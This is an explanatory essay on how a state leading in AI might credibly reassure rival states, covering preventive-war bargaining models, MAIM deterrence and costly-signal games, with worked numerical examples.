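# Reassurance and credible restraint offers from a leading AI state to its rivals

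## Why a leading AI state might reassure its rivals, and what it could offer

In international relations, reassurance is what a state says or does to try to convince another state that it won't be harmed if it holds back. Governments have long tried to reassure each other about their armies and nuclear weapons. More recently, a few researchers have asked whether a state that leads in artificial intelligence should reassure the states behind it.

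Several American companies say openly that they want to build systems that outperform people at most or all mental tasks. Such systems are usually called artificial general intelligence (AGI), or superintelligence if their abilities go far beyond human ones. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) see some chance that the United States will build them well before anyone else, because a small lead in AI could compound into a large one. The United States might then be able to design new weapons or carry out devastating cyberattacks. In the most extreme case, it could gain a decisive strategic advantage, which is a lead large enough to impose its will on all rivals and keep that position.

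If the state that is behind (the laggard) waits and the forecast comes true, from then on it will survive only with the leader's permission. If it attacks or sabotages the leader's AI projects now, it may well lose, but it still has a chance of winning. A government that believes the forecast could prefer that gamble, and Patell and Guest think it might even accept some risk of nuclear war. This could happen even if the leader has no aggressive plans, because the leader cannot prove that it won't form any later. Bargaining models of war start from this problem.

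The same reasoning applies whichever country is ahead. In RAND's *Infinite Potential*, an exercise on AGI and American security, participants discussed what would happen if China reached AGI first. Those who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity leaned towards acting against China's AI progress.

In his chapter of Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), Karl Mueller of RAND loosely defines preventive attack as a state's use of force, or something close to it such as a cyberattack, to weaken an adversary before a possible conflict. In a pre-emptive attack, by contrast, the attacker believes the other side is about to strike. An attacker who wanted to slow a rival's AI could target data centres, chip factories, power lines, the models themselves or the people who build them.

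Patell and Guest use "restraint" to mean a leading state's decision not to threaten another state's survival, even when the leader's AI would make that easy. The hard part is turning this decision into a credible commitment. A commitment is credible if other states expect the leader to keep it, either because keeping it will be in the leader's interest when the time comes or because the leader has made breaking it impossible.

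The security dilemma gets in the way. When one state arms for its own safety, its rivals feel less safe and respond in kind, and all of them can end up worse off though none wanted it. AI is a bad case of this because, as Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe point out in another chapter of the same volume, its civilian and military uses are virtually impossible to tell apart. A rival who sees a new data centre has little way of knowing what it is for.

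### How large the American lead might be

Most of this literature casts the United States as leader and China as the main rival. How far ahead the United States is remains a matter of judgement. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* (February 2026), Michael Mazarr wrote that American officials and AI leaders assume they are ahead and can stay there. On his reading of most reports, Chinese experts do not see a moment of profound disadvantage approaching, and expect a gradual contest in which using AI matters as much as having the best model. Patell and Guest, writing the same month, claimed only "some chance" of a large American lead. Vaynman and Volpe had been more doubtful in September 2025. They expected the major powers to reach each milestone at roughly the same time, and took the models of the Chinese company DeepSeek as a sign of convergence.

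These are impressions rather than measurements, but they suggest that the United States does not yet hold the decisive lead that people expect or fear. Oscar Delaney adds in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* that reaching superintelligence a week early would not by itself bring supremacy. That depends on the gap in capability, and China would probably keep its independence if its systems stayed nearly as good as America's.

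A large lead in AI might also give a state less of an advantage than people think. James Fearon, a political scientist whose chapter appears alongside Mueller's, argues that AGI will not free anyone from nuclear retaliation. A leading state planning to disarm its rival would have to find every submarine and mobile launcher, and it could not rehearse the attack. Even if it had a perfect missile shield, the rival could still smuggle a bomb into a port. If Fearon is right, the fear behind preventive attack is largely mistaken. But Mueller has a good reply to this kind of argument: leaders act on what they believe about AGI, and a false belief can start a war as easily as a true one. Fearon's argument does make the leading state's task look more manageable, since it would be correcting an exaggerated fear rather than talking a rival out of a sound one.

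### Three ways to avert an attack

Mueller sorts the leader's options into three groups, which follow the old categories of deterrence theory.

Under "protect and preempt", the leader makes attacks fail by defending, hiding, hardening or duplicating its facilities. In the aggressive version, it destroys the rival's means of attack first. Most of the cost comes up front, and the rival can still attack whatever the leader left exposed.

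Under "threaten and respond", the leader promises to retaliate. This can be cheaper, and the United States already pays for the forces. But it works badly against an attacker who expects to stay hidden, and a cyberattack or discreet sabotage may leave the victim unsure whom to punish.

A government deciding whether to attack compares attacking with doing nothing. Under "reassure and reward", the leading state can make doing nothing look better by offering pledges, shared gains and openness. Mueller cites Japan in 1941 as a warning, because strategic desperation helped drive its government into a disastrous war.

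The approaches overlap and sometimes conflict. A leader cannot make its data centres as safe as possible and also leave them vulnerable as a guarantee of its good behaviour. Sharing technology may reassure a rival but also strengthen it. Mueller identifies measures that avoid these conflicts, such as spare capacity and better tools for tracing cyberattacks, which pose little threat to others.

### What the leader could offer

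The offers fall roughly into four groups, and the first is a pledge not to coerce other countries. Patell and Guest suggest that the American government could publicly pledge to use powerful AI only in ways that respect other countries' sovereignty. A government that planned to break this pledge could still make it, so it offers rivals little reassurance unless breaking it would seriously harm the government that made it.

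Sharing the benefits of AI gives the lagging state a stake in the leader's success. If the United States used powerful AI to eradicate diseases faster, its rivals would gain too, and American progress would look less like a pure loss to Beijing. But a benefit such as a malaria cure would do little to reassure a government that expects to lose its independence.

Transparency lets others see what the leader has and how the leader governs it. The US Defense Department keeps its most sensitive weapons in Special Access Programs, and the Secretary of Defense can waive normal reporting so that only a few senior members and staff of congressional committees hear about a programme. Patell and Guest propose barring that waiver for weapons derived from AI. China would then know that more people in Washington could object to the weapons' use, though it still would not see the weapons themselves. Patell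 and Guest admit that the change could backfire, since a new rule about AI-derived weapons may suggest that such weapons are coming.

The most far-reaching offers are joint projects, such as collaborative AI development between American and Chinese firms, which Mueller mentions. He adds that even a multinational project without China might reassure Beijing somewhat, if Chinese leaders thought that America's allies would restrain the United States.

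Mueller warns that reputations change slowly and that a suspicious audience will always find some act or remark that confirms its suspicion. Rewards also have a credibility problem, because the giver can stop giving. They work best when they are ongoing and depend on good behaviour, so that neither side gains much by walking away. For the near term, he thinks reassurance may suit America's dealings with other AI powers better than its dealings with China, though he still recommends Sino-American dialogue on AI risk.

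### Deterrence by sabotage

The most widely discussed proposal relies on threats instead. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, describes a balance it calls mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If one state bids for sole control of superintelligence, its rivals disable the project by covertly sabotaging the training of its models or physically wrecking the facilities. Because each state expects this, none makes the bid. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang deny that they are calling for attacks. They say that states already have the means and the motive to threaten destabilising AI projects, and that the sensible course is to keep the resulting standoff stable.

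Delaney breaks the argument into three claims: that China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence, that China then sabotages American AI badly enough to delay it by at least six months, and that the United States backs down rather than risk a world war. He puts about 70% on the first claim, 60% on the second if the first holds, and 60% on the third if the first two hold. Multiplying these gives a probability of roughly 25% that all three hold. These are his personal estimates, but they make it easy to see where the argument could fail.

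Mazarr, who had already criticised MAIM with two RAND colleagues, thinks it fails early. Without nuclear weapons, he says, neither country could hit the hundreds of AI targets in the other's homeland. Neither could be sure how far the other had got, and there is no obvious threshold for striking. A state that thought it could reach superintelligence before it was attacked would have a reason to hurry. He also thinks MAIM gets the Cold War backwards. Nuclear peace rested on each side's ability to retaliate, which made striking first pointless, whereas MAIM makes the first strike the normal tool of enforcement.

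One reply Delaney collects is that deterrence can survive a vague threshold. Russia does not know exactly which incursion would lead NATO to shoot down a jet, and it is still cautious. Another is that a state could begin with cyberattacks and small sabotage, which would show its rival where the limits lie before anyone fired a missile. This second reply weakens Mazarr's point about targets, which applies mainly to missile strikes. The NATO comparison is less convincing because a mistake over an air patrol may lead to the loss of a jet, while misjudging a rival's progress towards superintelligence could start a war between nuclear powers over a nonexistent danger.

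The most important assumption for reassurance concerns trust. Hendrycks and Adam Khoja, answering critics of MAIM, wrote that "states cannot trust that rivals won't use ASI [artificial superintelligence] against them". Patell and Guest object that this overlooks the possibility that a state might try to earn that trust. Delaney is closer to Hendrycks and Khoja. He finds it hard to imagine anything the United States could say or do beforehand that would bind it once it had a decisive advantage, because ordinary international pressure would no longer constrain it.

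He does leave some room for restraint. Even if it could win, a dominant United States might find that crushing China cost more in lost trade and diverted resources than it was worth. If some Chinese warheads had survived, American cities would also still be at risk. A promise of restraint is easier to believe if the United States would probably hold back anyway.

### Resilience, riding it out, and two meanings of restraint

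Mazarr proposes an alternative strategy, which he calls Resilient Equilibrium. It assumes instead that superintelligence will arrive in many small steps, unevenly across fields, so no country will gain every advantage at once. The United States and China would formally commit not to attack each other's AI progress, and the United States would avoid using new AI capabilities in ways that suggest it means to subjugate anyone. The United States would also gather better intelligence on AI abroad and keep investing so as not to fall decisively behind. The strategy centres on resilience, which covers dispersing and hardening AI facilities and making society able to keep working through a cyberattack or an engineered epidemic.

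Mazarr's design relies only partly on promises because, he says, there is too little trust between the two countries to rely on them more. His no-attack commitment would reassure China that its data centres are safe today, but not about what the United States will do with superintelligence later, which is the fear that Patell and Guest's pledge addresses. The scheme also depends on gradual progress, and Mazarr concedes that the calm could break if one country jumped far ahead.

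*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also emphasizes resilience. It proposes getting through the transition, whatever course it takes, by hardening the American AI ecosystem and building the means to counter an adversary's fast-changing AI-enabled weapons. It aims neither to win the race nor to slow it. Hardening gives a laggard less to gain from attacking, but it does not address the fear that made an attack tempting. It also removes the vulnerability that supporters of MAIM rely on to restrain the leader.

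Lonergan and Jensen (2026) also use "restraint" in the title of their essay *AI and Grand Strategy*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, but they use it as scholars of American foreign policy do. They want fewer military commitments abroad, more attention to the economy, and less alarm about China, whose pursuit of AI dominance they do not consider an existential threat. They do not propose that a leading state promise to spare its rivals after gaining a decisive lead. Their advice to rely less on punitive trade controls might calm Beijing, but they also favour lighter regulation and heavy investment at home, which would help American firms pull further ahead and could add to Beijing's fears.

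Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that the assumptions that make a race to superintelligence attractive also make it extremely dangerous. If superintelligence would give a state a decisive military advantage, its rivals have strong reason to fight before it gains that advantage. Never building superintelligence would remove the problem. Patell and Guest set that option aside and ask what a leading state could do if it goes ahead.

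They propose combining many measures, none of which would be enough alone. Diplomacy comes first. The United States could then write respect for sovereignty into the documents that set out how its AI systems should behave, appoint officials with a record of caution about using force, and give Congress more say over first strikes. For acute danger, they discuss far more speculative steps, such as placing valuable assets with a third party who would keep them if the United States broke its word.

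Their argument relies on the possibility that Chinese leaders are unsure whether a decisive advantage is possible, whether the United States is on course to get one, or whether Washington would use it against them. They do not claim that reassurance would satisfy a China certain both that America will gain such an advantage and that it wants to use it. The more doubt a government has, the less reassurance it takes to keep it from seeing war as the better option. The promise also need not last forever if the lagging state expects to catch up.

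### Is reassurance an undue concession?

Patell and Guest argue that a leading state serves its own interests by promising its rivals not to use its greatest advantage, though some readers will object to giving an adversary anything. Restraint makes a preventive war less likely, and such a war with a power of nearly equal strength would do enormous damage even to the winner. In exchange, the leader gives up only the freedom to destroy its rivals. Patell and Guest cite the Cold War, when the United States at times shaped its nuclear forces for stability rather than for the best chance of winning a nuclear war.

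The reply is sound only if the risk is real. Mueller notes that Chinese leaders may have no interest in preventive attack. They might let the Americans reach AGI first, steal what they can, and bet on using it better. In that case, major concessions would be aimed at preventing an attack that nobody was planning. Measures that give up little are still easy to justify, but giving up valuable assets or military options needs much stronger evidence of danger. Rivals may also press for further promises once a leader shows that it can bind itself, and some of those would go well beyond respect for their sovereignty. Patell and Guest leave this bargaining risk for future research.

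## Formal models: why a rising state cannot promise future restraint

War destroys some of what the two sides are fighting over, and governments usually know this beforehand. Both sides would be better off agreeing to the likely result without fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asked why they so often fail to do so. One of his answers concerns states whose power is growing, and most later arguments about AI and preventive attack build on it.

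### A bargain that both sides prefer to war

Suppose two people have to divide $100. If they can't agree, each can pay $20 to fight for the whole sum, with an even chance of winning. Fighting is worth $30 to each of them on average (half of $100, minus $20). Both therefore do better with any split that gives each of them between $31 and $69.

The same reasoning applies to states. Let p be the probability that state A wins a war against state B, and let c_A and c_B be what the war would cost each of them, as fractions of the prize. A expects p − c_A from fighting and B expects 1 − p − c_B, so any division that gives A a share between p − c_A and p + c_B is better for both than war. This range widens as c_A and c_B increase.

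Fearon's argument assumes that there is a true probability of victory, that neither government enjoys gambling, and that the prize can be divided. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, argues that a deal exists even when the prize cannot be divided, as seems to be the case with a government's survival. Instead of fighting a war that one side would win 40% of the time, the two could draw lots at the same odds and avoid the destruction. Nobody expects the loser of such a draw to give up its country, but that is because the two sides lack a way to enforce the bargain, not because no bargain exists.

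### How a shift in power destroys the bargain

Fearon then lets the two states bargain repeatedly while one of them grows stronger. In each period the rising state makes a demand, and the other state either accepts it or fights. A war ends the bargaining, because the winner takes the prize in all later periods. The rising state's chance of winning a war increases once, between the first and second periods, and then stays constant.

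From the second period on, the rising state will demand everything the declining state would rather give up than fight for, and both states can foresee this. The rising state can hand over the first period's whole prize, but it can't commit itself to restraint in later periods. If the coming loss of power is large enough compared with the damage from war, the declining state does better to fight immediately.

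In this model, neither state is unusually greedy, and the two agree about who would win a war and understand each other's motives perfectly. The declining state fights because it dislikes the peace it would have to accept, not because it expects a later attack. Fearon illustrates this with the 1991 war over Kuwait. If Iraq had gone on to conquer Saudi Arabia, it would not have invaded the United States, but it could have pushed up the price of oil. One could predict that without knowing anything about Saddam Hussein's future intentions.

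Fearon's grimmer example is Europe before 1914, when German leaders feared the growth of the Russian army. Russia might have liked to promise that it would never push hard enough in the Balkans to endanger Austria-Hungary, Germany's ally, but the promise was hardly worth proposing because a stronger Russia would have pushed harder there anyway. In July 1914, German leaders seem to have hoped at first that Russia would back down. On his reading, their fear of Russian growth made them more willing to risk a war, though he doesn't claim that it caused the First World War by itself.

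If this is right, China could believe an American promise of restraint was sincere and still expect the terms to get worse after the United States pulled ahead, so goodwill alone would not reassure it.

### Powell's condition

Powell found that the same mechanism explains several kinds of conflict, including coups and long civil wars, and he reduced it to one inequality.

Two states divide a prize worth 1 in every period. A discount factor δ, between 0 and 1, measures how much they value the next period compared with the present one. All the periods together are worth B = 1/(1 − δ). State 1, which is rising, can secure a value of M₁(t) by fighting at time t, and state 2 can secure M₂(t).

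To keep the peace at time t, state 1 must offer state 2 at least M₂(t). It can give away all of the current prize, which is worth 1. Its promises about the future have a limit, because it will never settle for less than M₁(t+1), the amount it could get by fighting in the next period. The most it can credibly offer is therefore 1 + δ[B − M₁(t+1)]. If this is less than M₂(t), state 2 fights. Rearranging the terms gives Powell's condition for war:

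δM₁(t+1) − M₁(t) > B − [M₁(t) + M₂(t)]

The left side measures how much the riser's power grows in one period. The right side is the bargaining surplus, which is the total to be divided minus what the two states could get by fighting. The bargain fails when the riser's power grows in one period by more than this surplus.

A simpler version holds for very patient states. If war destroys a fraction d of the prize, and the riser's chance of winning goes up by Δ, the declining state fights when Δ(1 − d) > d. If war would destroy a fifth of the prize, the declining state fights only if the riser's chances would improve by more than 25 percentage points. If war would destroy half, no improvement is large enough. This result is less reassuring for nuclear powers than it looks, because the formula assumes that war would be as destructive for the riser after the shift as before it. A leader with a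 decisive strategic advantage might be able to win with almost no losses.

Powell also describes how war can start without a shift in power, because a state that can deter its rival forever may still find the expense intolerable. In 1953 President Eisenhower wrote to his Secretary of State that if the cost of staying ahead of the Soviet Union continued indefinitely, it might force the United States to consider starting a war at the best available moment. An endless AI arms race could put either country in this position. A pledge of restraint would help only if the other side trusted it enough to spend less.

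### A worked example

The numbers in this example are illustrative and are not estimates for the United States or China. The example uses Fearon's version of the model, in which the leading state makes all the demands.

The prize is worth 1 per period and the discount factor is 0.9, so the whole stream is worth 10. The laggard would win a war with probability 0.4 today, but only 0.05 from the next period on, when the leader has its new AI. War lowers the laggard's payoff by 2.

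Fighting now is worth 0.4 × 10 − 2 = 2 to the laggard. Fighting later would be worth 0.05 × 10 − 2 = −1.5, so the laggard would then accept any offer, even nothing. The leader knows this and will offer nothing then. The most it can offer now is today's whole prize, which is worth 1. That is less than the 2 the laggard expects from fighting now, so the laggard attacks.

A much better deal would give the laggard 0.4 today and about 18% of the prize in every later period, which is worth as much to it as fighting (0.4 + 9 × 0.178 is about 2). The leader would keep the other 82% and avoid a war that it has a 40% chance of losing. It would gladly sign this agreement today, but after the shift it would have no reason to honor it.

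If the cost of war were above 3, fighting now would be worth less than 1, and handing over today's prize would be enough to keep the peace without any promise about the future.

Economic growth also reduces the share that the laggard would need to refrain from attacking. Suppose that the leader's AI made the future prize ten times larger and that an attack would forfeit the growth. The laggard would then need less than 2% of the larger prize. Delaney, in *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, likewise argues that a rival would find a share of the abundance from superintelligence far more attractive than risking nuclear war, if it could count on getting that share. Growth makes a promise to share benefits easier to keep, but the leader could still break it.

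The leader's war costs also matter. Powell's condition leaves more room for a bargain than Fearon's version because it counts everything the leader would give up rather than fight, even if the leader would prefer to give up nothing. After the shift, the leader could secure 9.5 by fighting, minus its war costs. If those costs are below about 0.6, no bargain can survive. If they are 2, the same as the laggard's, the leader would concede up to 2.25 (in today's value) rather than fight. Adding today's prize brings the total to 3.25, more than the 2 the laggard needs. The laggard might not get that much, because the outcome depends on who can hold out longer in the bargaining. But a promise from the leader has a better chance if war would still hurt the leader after it had pulled ahead.

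Fearon suggests that a rising state could also give away some of the sources of its new strength. European governments once did this regularly and called it compensation. They expected a state that gained territory to let its rivals gain something too, so that the rivals had less reason to attack it. The closest AI equivalent would be giving a rival chips or models, which would reduce the shift in power itself and wouldn't depend on the leader keeping a promise afterwards.

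The laggard also has a commitment problem. If it could bind itself to fight in the second period rather than accept worse terms, the leader would gain less from its new strength, and the laggard would not need to attack in the first period. But fighting in the second period would be a terrible choice for the laggard, so its threat is hard to believe.

### When the laggard is unsure

So far the laggard has known what its future share will be. Suppose instead that it keeps its 0.4 share forever unless the leader's advantage turns out to be decisive, in which case it gets nothing after today. If the laggard puts the chance of a decisive lead at q, peace is worth 0.4 + 3.6 × (1 − q) to it. This is more than 2, the value of fighting, as long as q is below about 56%. If the leader gave it all of today's prize, the threshold would rise to about 72%.

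Estimates of that probability vary widely. Delaney thinks it more than 50% likely that a country which developed superintelligence alone would gain a decisive strategic advantage. A reader who had spent part of a year on the question replied that the chance was below 10%, because so many hard things would have to go right at once. Both figures assume that one country develops superintelligence alone, so the overall probability would be lower. Patell and Guest rely on this kind of doubt. In the example, reassurance is sufficient once the laggard puts its chance of ending up with nothing below 56%, so a government that agreed with the reader would wait.

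A laggard may also be unsure how far the leader has already got. Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro (2014) studied this problem in *Known Unknowns*. Fearon and Powell treat the shift in power as something that happens on its own, as when one economy outgrows another. In Debs and Monteiro's model, a state chooses to cause the shift by investing in weapons. If its rival can see the investment, the threat of preventive war deters the state from arming and peace holds. If the rival can't see it, the state may be tempted to arm in secret and present the result as a fait accompli. The rival knows this and may attack without conclusive evidence that the state is arming. The more effective preventive wars are, the more likely a state is to launch one against a country that isn't arming. Debs and Monteiro's main case is the American invasion of Iraq in 2003.

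AI seems to fit this model uncomfortably well. As Delaney points out, satellite images can give a fair idea of a data centre's capacity but not of the algorithms running inside, and rivals will find capabilities even harder to judge as companies keep their best models internal for longer.

However, openness keeps the peace in Debs and Monteiro's model because it stops the state from arming, and it doesn't make a state that has already armed any more trustworthy. If a leader showed everyone its progress and then carried on, Fearon's model would apply again, and its rival would now know exactly how much it was about to lose. Powell offers a historical parallel in Britain, which became more willing to fight in 1939 as it learned that no concession it could bear would satisfy Hitler. Delaney also worries that openness about AI could backfire, though he expects it to reduce the chance of war on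 balance.

### Would nuclear weapons protect the laggard?

The models depend heavily on each side's chance of winning a war. In his 2025 chapter for Kreps and colleagues, Fearon argues that nuclear weapons have largely removed the connection between strength and conquest, and that AGI won't restore it. North Korea has less than half of South Korea's population and a tiny economy, but its nuclear forces make it quite secure against invasion, and the much richer United States has not been able to coerce it into giving them up.

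Fearon compares conflict between great powers before 1945 to a wrestling match, in which size and strength count. Nuclear weapons made it more like an auction. Each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear escalation, and a weaker country can outbid a stronger one if it cares more about what is at stake. A country usually cares more about its own survival than its enemy cares about destroying it.

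In the worked example, the laggard would therefore keep a lasting share after the shift instead of getting nothing. That share would depend on its own weapons rather than on the leader's promise. If it includes the laggard's political survival and home territory, it could well be worth more than the 18% the laggard needs.

This protection is weaker for territory that matters less to the defender. Fearon accepts that AI could help a state seize or hold such territory, for example if China tried to disable American forces at the start of an attack on Taiwan. He also expects a dangerous transition. If AI made a country's nuclear forces easier to find, that country would take countermeasures, some of which could themselves be risky. He thinks a planned first strike is unlikely and worries more about two frightened governments in a crisis. Powell's model covers that case too. When striking first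 brings a large advantage, a state that waits gives that advantage to its rival, which has the same effect as any other sudden shift in power.

The models also support Mueller's point about false beliefs. A laggard that expects its chances to fall to 5% makes the same calculation whether or not it is right, so Fearon's argument prevents war only if governments accept it.

### Slow shifts and temporary leads

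The speed of the shift matters as much as its size. Powell examines a related model by Fearon in which two states bargain over territory that is itself a source of military power. If each small concession changes the balance only slightly, they never fight, because one state keeps conceding territory and finds each concession no worse than war. They may fight if a single concession causes a jump in power, for example because it includes a mountain pass. When Powell assumes that war destroys a fixed fraction of the prize, a small jump is no longer enough, and only a fairly large one guarantees war.

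Similarly, suppose the laggard's chance of winning in the worked example fell by five percentage points per period rather than by 35 at once. The leader could then keep the peace by giving it 65% of the prize in the first period, followed by 60%, 55%, 50% and then nothing. These shares have a total present value of exactly 2, the same as fighting. If the first drop were more than about nine points, even the whole of the first period's prize would not be enough to prevent war. The slower decline avoids war, but the laggard still ends up with nothing.

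Several arguments suggest that AI would shift usable military power more slowly than the models' abilities improve. Katzke and Futerman argue that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage only if it caused an extremely rapid leap in capability and also undermined nuclear deterrence. If the gains came gradually, other states could start their own projects and keep up. Fearon and Mueller both expect delays between inventing something and using it. A brilliant design for a drone swarm still requires factories, trained troops and thousands of small decisions, and Mueller thinks that armies and economies would need more than a few years to absorb AGI. These arguments are weaker for software that can do damage without new factories, such as tools for cyberattacks.

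A lead might also be temporary. Suppose the laggard in the example gets 0.4 today, nothing while the leader is ahead, and 0.4 again for good once it has caught up. It would rather wait than fight only if the lead lasts seven periods or fewer. Waiting also makes sense only if the laggard survives intact until it can catch up, and a decisive advantage would leave it no way to do so.

### What the models leave out

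None of these thresholds applies to an actual government. A small change in the assumed cost of war or odds of victory can change the predicted outcome from attack to peace, and nobody knows the true values for the United States and China. The models can show that a certain fear is consistent with rational behaviour and which quantities would strengthen or weaken it, but not how likely an attack is. Fearon concedes that the lack of a world authority to enforce agreements is a constant in international politics, so it can't explain why one dispute ends in war and another doesn't. The explanation must lie in things that vary, such as the size of the shift in power and the cost of fighting.

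The basic models also treat each country as a single actor. Powell relaxes this assumption by dividing one country into two factions. If winning a war makes the ruling faction more likely to stay in power, it may choose to fight even though the country as a whole would do better under a settlement. Similarly, an American offer that was good for China could fail because it wasn't good for the people who govern China.

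The assumption in Fearon's model of preventive war that matters most for reassurance is that the leader will always take whatever it can get. Some real governments might leave a helpless rival alone because they saw little to gain from crushing it, or because they thought doing so was wrong. If Beijing believed it might be dealing with such a government, it would have a reason to wait that the model leaves out. It would also have to work out which kind of government it was facing, a problem game theorists study with models of costly signals. Patell and Guest warn that a large shift in power makes this problem unusually hard. A government's good behaviour while other countries can still punish it is weak evidence of what it will do when they can't. Even a financial penalty that looks enormous today might seem trivial to a country whose economy AI had made many times larger.

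## Formal models: which costly signals could show restraint

Any government can promise restraint whatever it intends to do, so a rival will look for evidence that is harder to fake. Political scientists use the term "costly signal" for an act that reveals something about the actor's intentions through what the actor gives up, or that changes what the actor will want to do later. Mobilising troops in a crisis does both, because it shows that a government cares enough to bear the expense and leaves it better placed to fight. A leading AI state would instead need a signal that showed it would hold back.

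### Kydd's reassurance game

In *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (2000) and a 2005 book, the political scientist Andrew Kydd modeled how states might reassure each other. In his model, each of two states knows its own motives but not the other's. A benign state likes mutual cooperation best, while a hostile one would rather exploit a partner that cooperates. Kydd found that trustworthy states can reassure each other if they are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks to cooperate. He applied this to Mikhail Gorbachev's attempts to reassure the West at the end of the Cold War.

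Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, assign simple payoffs to the model. Both states choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. If both defect, each gets 0. A state that cooperates while the other defects gets −1. A benign state gets 2 from mutual cooperation and 1 from defecting while the other cooperates, and a hostile state gets the reverse. If they meet only once, a hostile state always defects, and a benign state should cooperate only if it thinks the other is at least 50% likely to be benign.

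In Kydd's model, two states meet twice, and the first meeting can matter less than the second. Suppose each state thinks there is a 20% chance that the other is benign, and the first meeting is worth half as much as the second. A hostile state that defects immediately expects a payoff of 0.2. If it instead cooperates at first to win the other's trust and exploit it at the second meeting, it expects only 0.1, because it gives up the immediate gain and has probably cooperated with another hostile state. A benign state expects 0.2 from cooperating at the first meeting and 0.1 from defecting. Each state's first move therefore reveals its motives, and two benign states can cooperate fully afterwards.

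With these payoffs and 20% trust, the first meeting must be worth between 40% and 67% of the second. Below that range, a hostile state will sometimes cooperate at first and betray later, and above it, a benign state won't risk cooperating. A workable range exists at any level of trust above zero, which is why Kydd, as Yoder and Haynes quote him, thought benign states could cooperate "no matter how mistrustful they are to begin with". Kydd (2000) also showed in *Overcoming Mistrust* that small first gestures can build trust among more than two players.

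But the range is very narrow when trust is low. At 10% trust, the first meeting must be worth between 20% and 25% of the second, and no government can measure its stakes that finely. When Yoder and Haynes had people play the game in a laboratory, low initial trust did far more harm than Kydd's theory predicts.

### Gestures that expose the sender

Offensive realists, who think states must always assume the worst about each other, doubt that a state can in practice find a gesture that is both convincing and safe enough to make. A hostile state would also make a gesture that gave up little, so such a gesture would prove nothing, and one that gave up a lot may be too dangerous for a benign state to risk.

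Montgomery (2006), in *Breaking out of the Security Dilemma*, examined this problem for military forces. To show that it has no aggressive plans, a state often has to make itself more vulnerable to attack. Montgomery argues that this is no easier when defence has the advantage over offence, because even hostile states then buy defensive weapons. Buying them therefore reveals little, and a benign state has to make large concessions to stand out. He concludes that a state can reveal its motives safely only when offensive and defensive forces are distinguishable and neither has the advantage.

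AI probably fails the distinguishability test, since the same data centre can be used to design vaccines or weapons. A leader could still signal restraint convincingly by giving its rival many advanced chips or leaving its own data centres open to attack. But if the rival turned out to be hostile, the leader would have armed it or given it an easy target.

A leading state that also relies on threats faces what Pauly calls the assurance dilemma in *Damned If They Do, Damned If They Don't* (2024). It must persuade its target that defiance will bring punishment and that compliance will not, but steps that make the threat more believable tend to make the assurance less believable. Even a severe and entirely believable threat can fail if the target expects to suffer either way, as Pauly illustrates with the bargaining over Iran's nuclear programme. In *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances*,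 Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro argue that the credibility of an assurance depends on the coercer's power and its reputation for restraint.

The United States might threaten to retaliate against anyone who sabotaged its AI projects. A decisive lead would make that threat very believable, but it would also give Beijing more reason to doubt that China would be safe if it left the projects alone.

### The leader's choice in Patell and Guest's game

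Patell and Guest adapt this kind of model to a state that expects to gain a decisive strategic advantage. The leader is either restrained or aggressive, and only the leader knows which. The leader first chooses a signal of size m, which may be zero. The rival sees the signal and decides whether to launch a preventive war. If it does, the game ends. Otherwise the leader gains its decisive advantage and decides whether to use it to dominate the rival.

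Each side loses c in a preventive war. If the leader never uses its advantage, both sides get 0 before subtracting any loss from signalling. The rival loses L if the leader dominates it, and L is greater than c, so the rival would rather fight now than be dominated. An aggressive leader gains V from domination, while a restrained one gains nothing.

Patell and Guest use the political scientist Kai Quek's classification of four kinds of cost that signals can impose. The four kinds differ in when the leading state incurs the cost and in whether its later behaviour changes the size of that cost.

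A leader ties its hands when it arranges to bear a cost only if it breaks its word, as when it makes a public pledge that it could be disgraced for breaking. It bears sunk costs, such as the expense of moving troops, immediately and whatever happens next. Instalment costs come later, but the leader also bears them however it behaves. Quek's example is the upkeep of a nuclear base abroad. A leader bears reducible costs at the start and can recover them later. Quek's example is bomb shelters, which are expensive to build but reduce a country's losses if it goes to war. Patell and Guest reverse this by imagining a deposit that the leader gets back if it does not dominate its rival.

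The table shows what an aggressive leader gets after choosing each kind of signal.

| Kind of cost | It dominates the rival | It holds back | The rival attacks first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | V − m | 0 | −c |
| Sunk | V − m | −m | −c − m |
| Instalment | V − m | −m | −c |
| Reducible | V − m | 0 | −c − m |

With sunk and instalment costs, the leader always gains exactly V more from dominating than from holding back. It incurs m either way, so m doesn't affect what it does with its advantage. Such a signal could reassure the rival only if restrained leaders sent it and aggressive ones refused to.

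A numerical example shows why this doesn't happen. Suppose V is 10, c is 4, and the rival attacks any leader that sends no signal. A restrained leader will give up as much as 4 to avoid the war. An aggressive leader will give up as much as 14, because it avoids the same war and also gets to dominate its rival afterwards. It will therefore match whatever a restrained leader is willing to give up, and the rival learns nothing from the signal.

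With signals of resolve, a government that cares deeply about a dispute will usually sacrifice more than an indifferent one to show that it will fight, so an opponent can learn something useful from the sacrifice. But when a leading state tries to signal restraint, the dangerous type of state has the most to gain from the signal.

Another weakness of AI safety spending as a signal, Patell and Guest point out, is that companies and governments want obedient AI systems anyway. If Washington paid researchers to make AI systems reliably follow rules that respect other countries' sovereignty, rivals would learn little about its intentions unless it also publicly promised restraint. Patell and Guest do see one indirect use for sunk costs, since voters might be angrier about a broken promise if the country had spent a lot of money to make it.

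### How large a penalty would have to be

Tying hands works differently because the leader is penalized only if it breaks its promise. If the penalty m is at least V, which is 10 in the example, even an aggressive leader does no better by dominating its rival than by holding back. Both types then make the promise and keep it, so the rival can rely on it without knowing which type it faces.

Patell and Guest also ask whether a promise could separate the two types, so that only a restrained leader would make it. With the payoffs described so far, it can't, because an aggressive leader would always make the promise too. If the penalty for breaking it was too high, an aggressive leader could keep it and get 0, which is better than losing 4 in a war.

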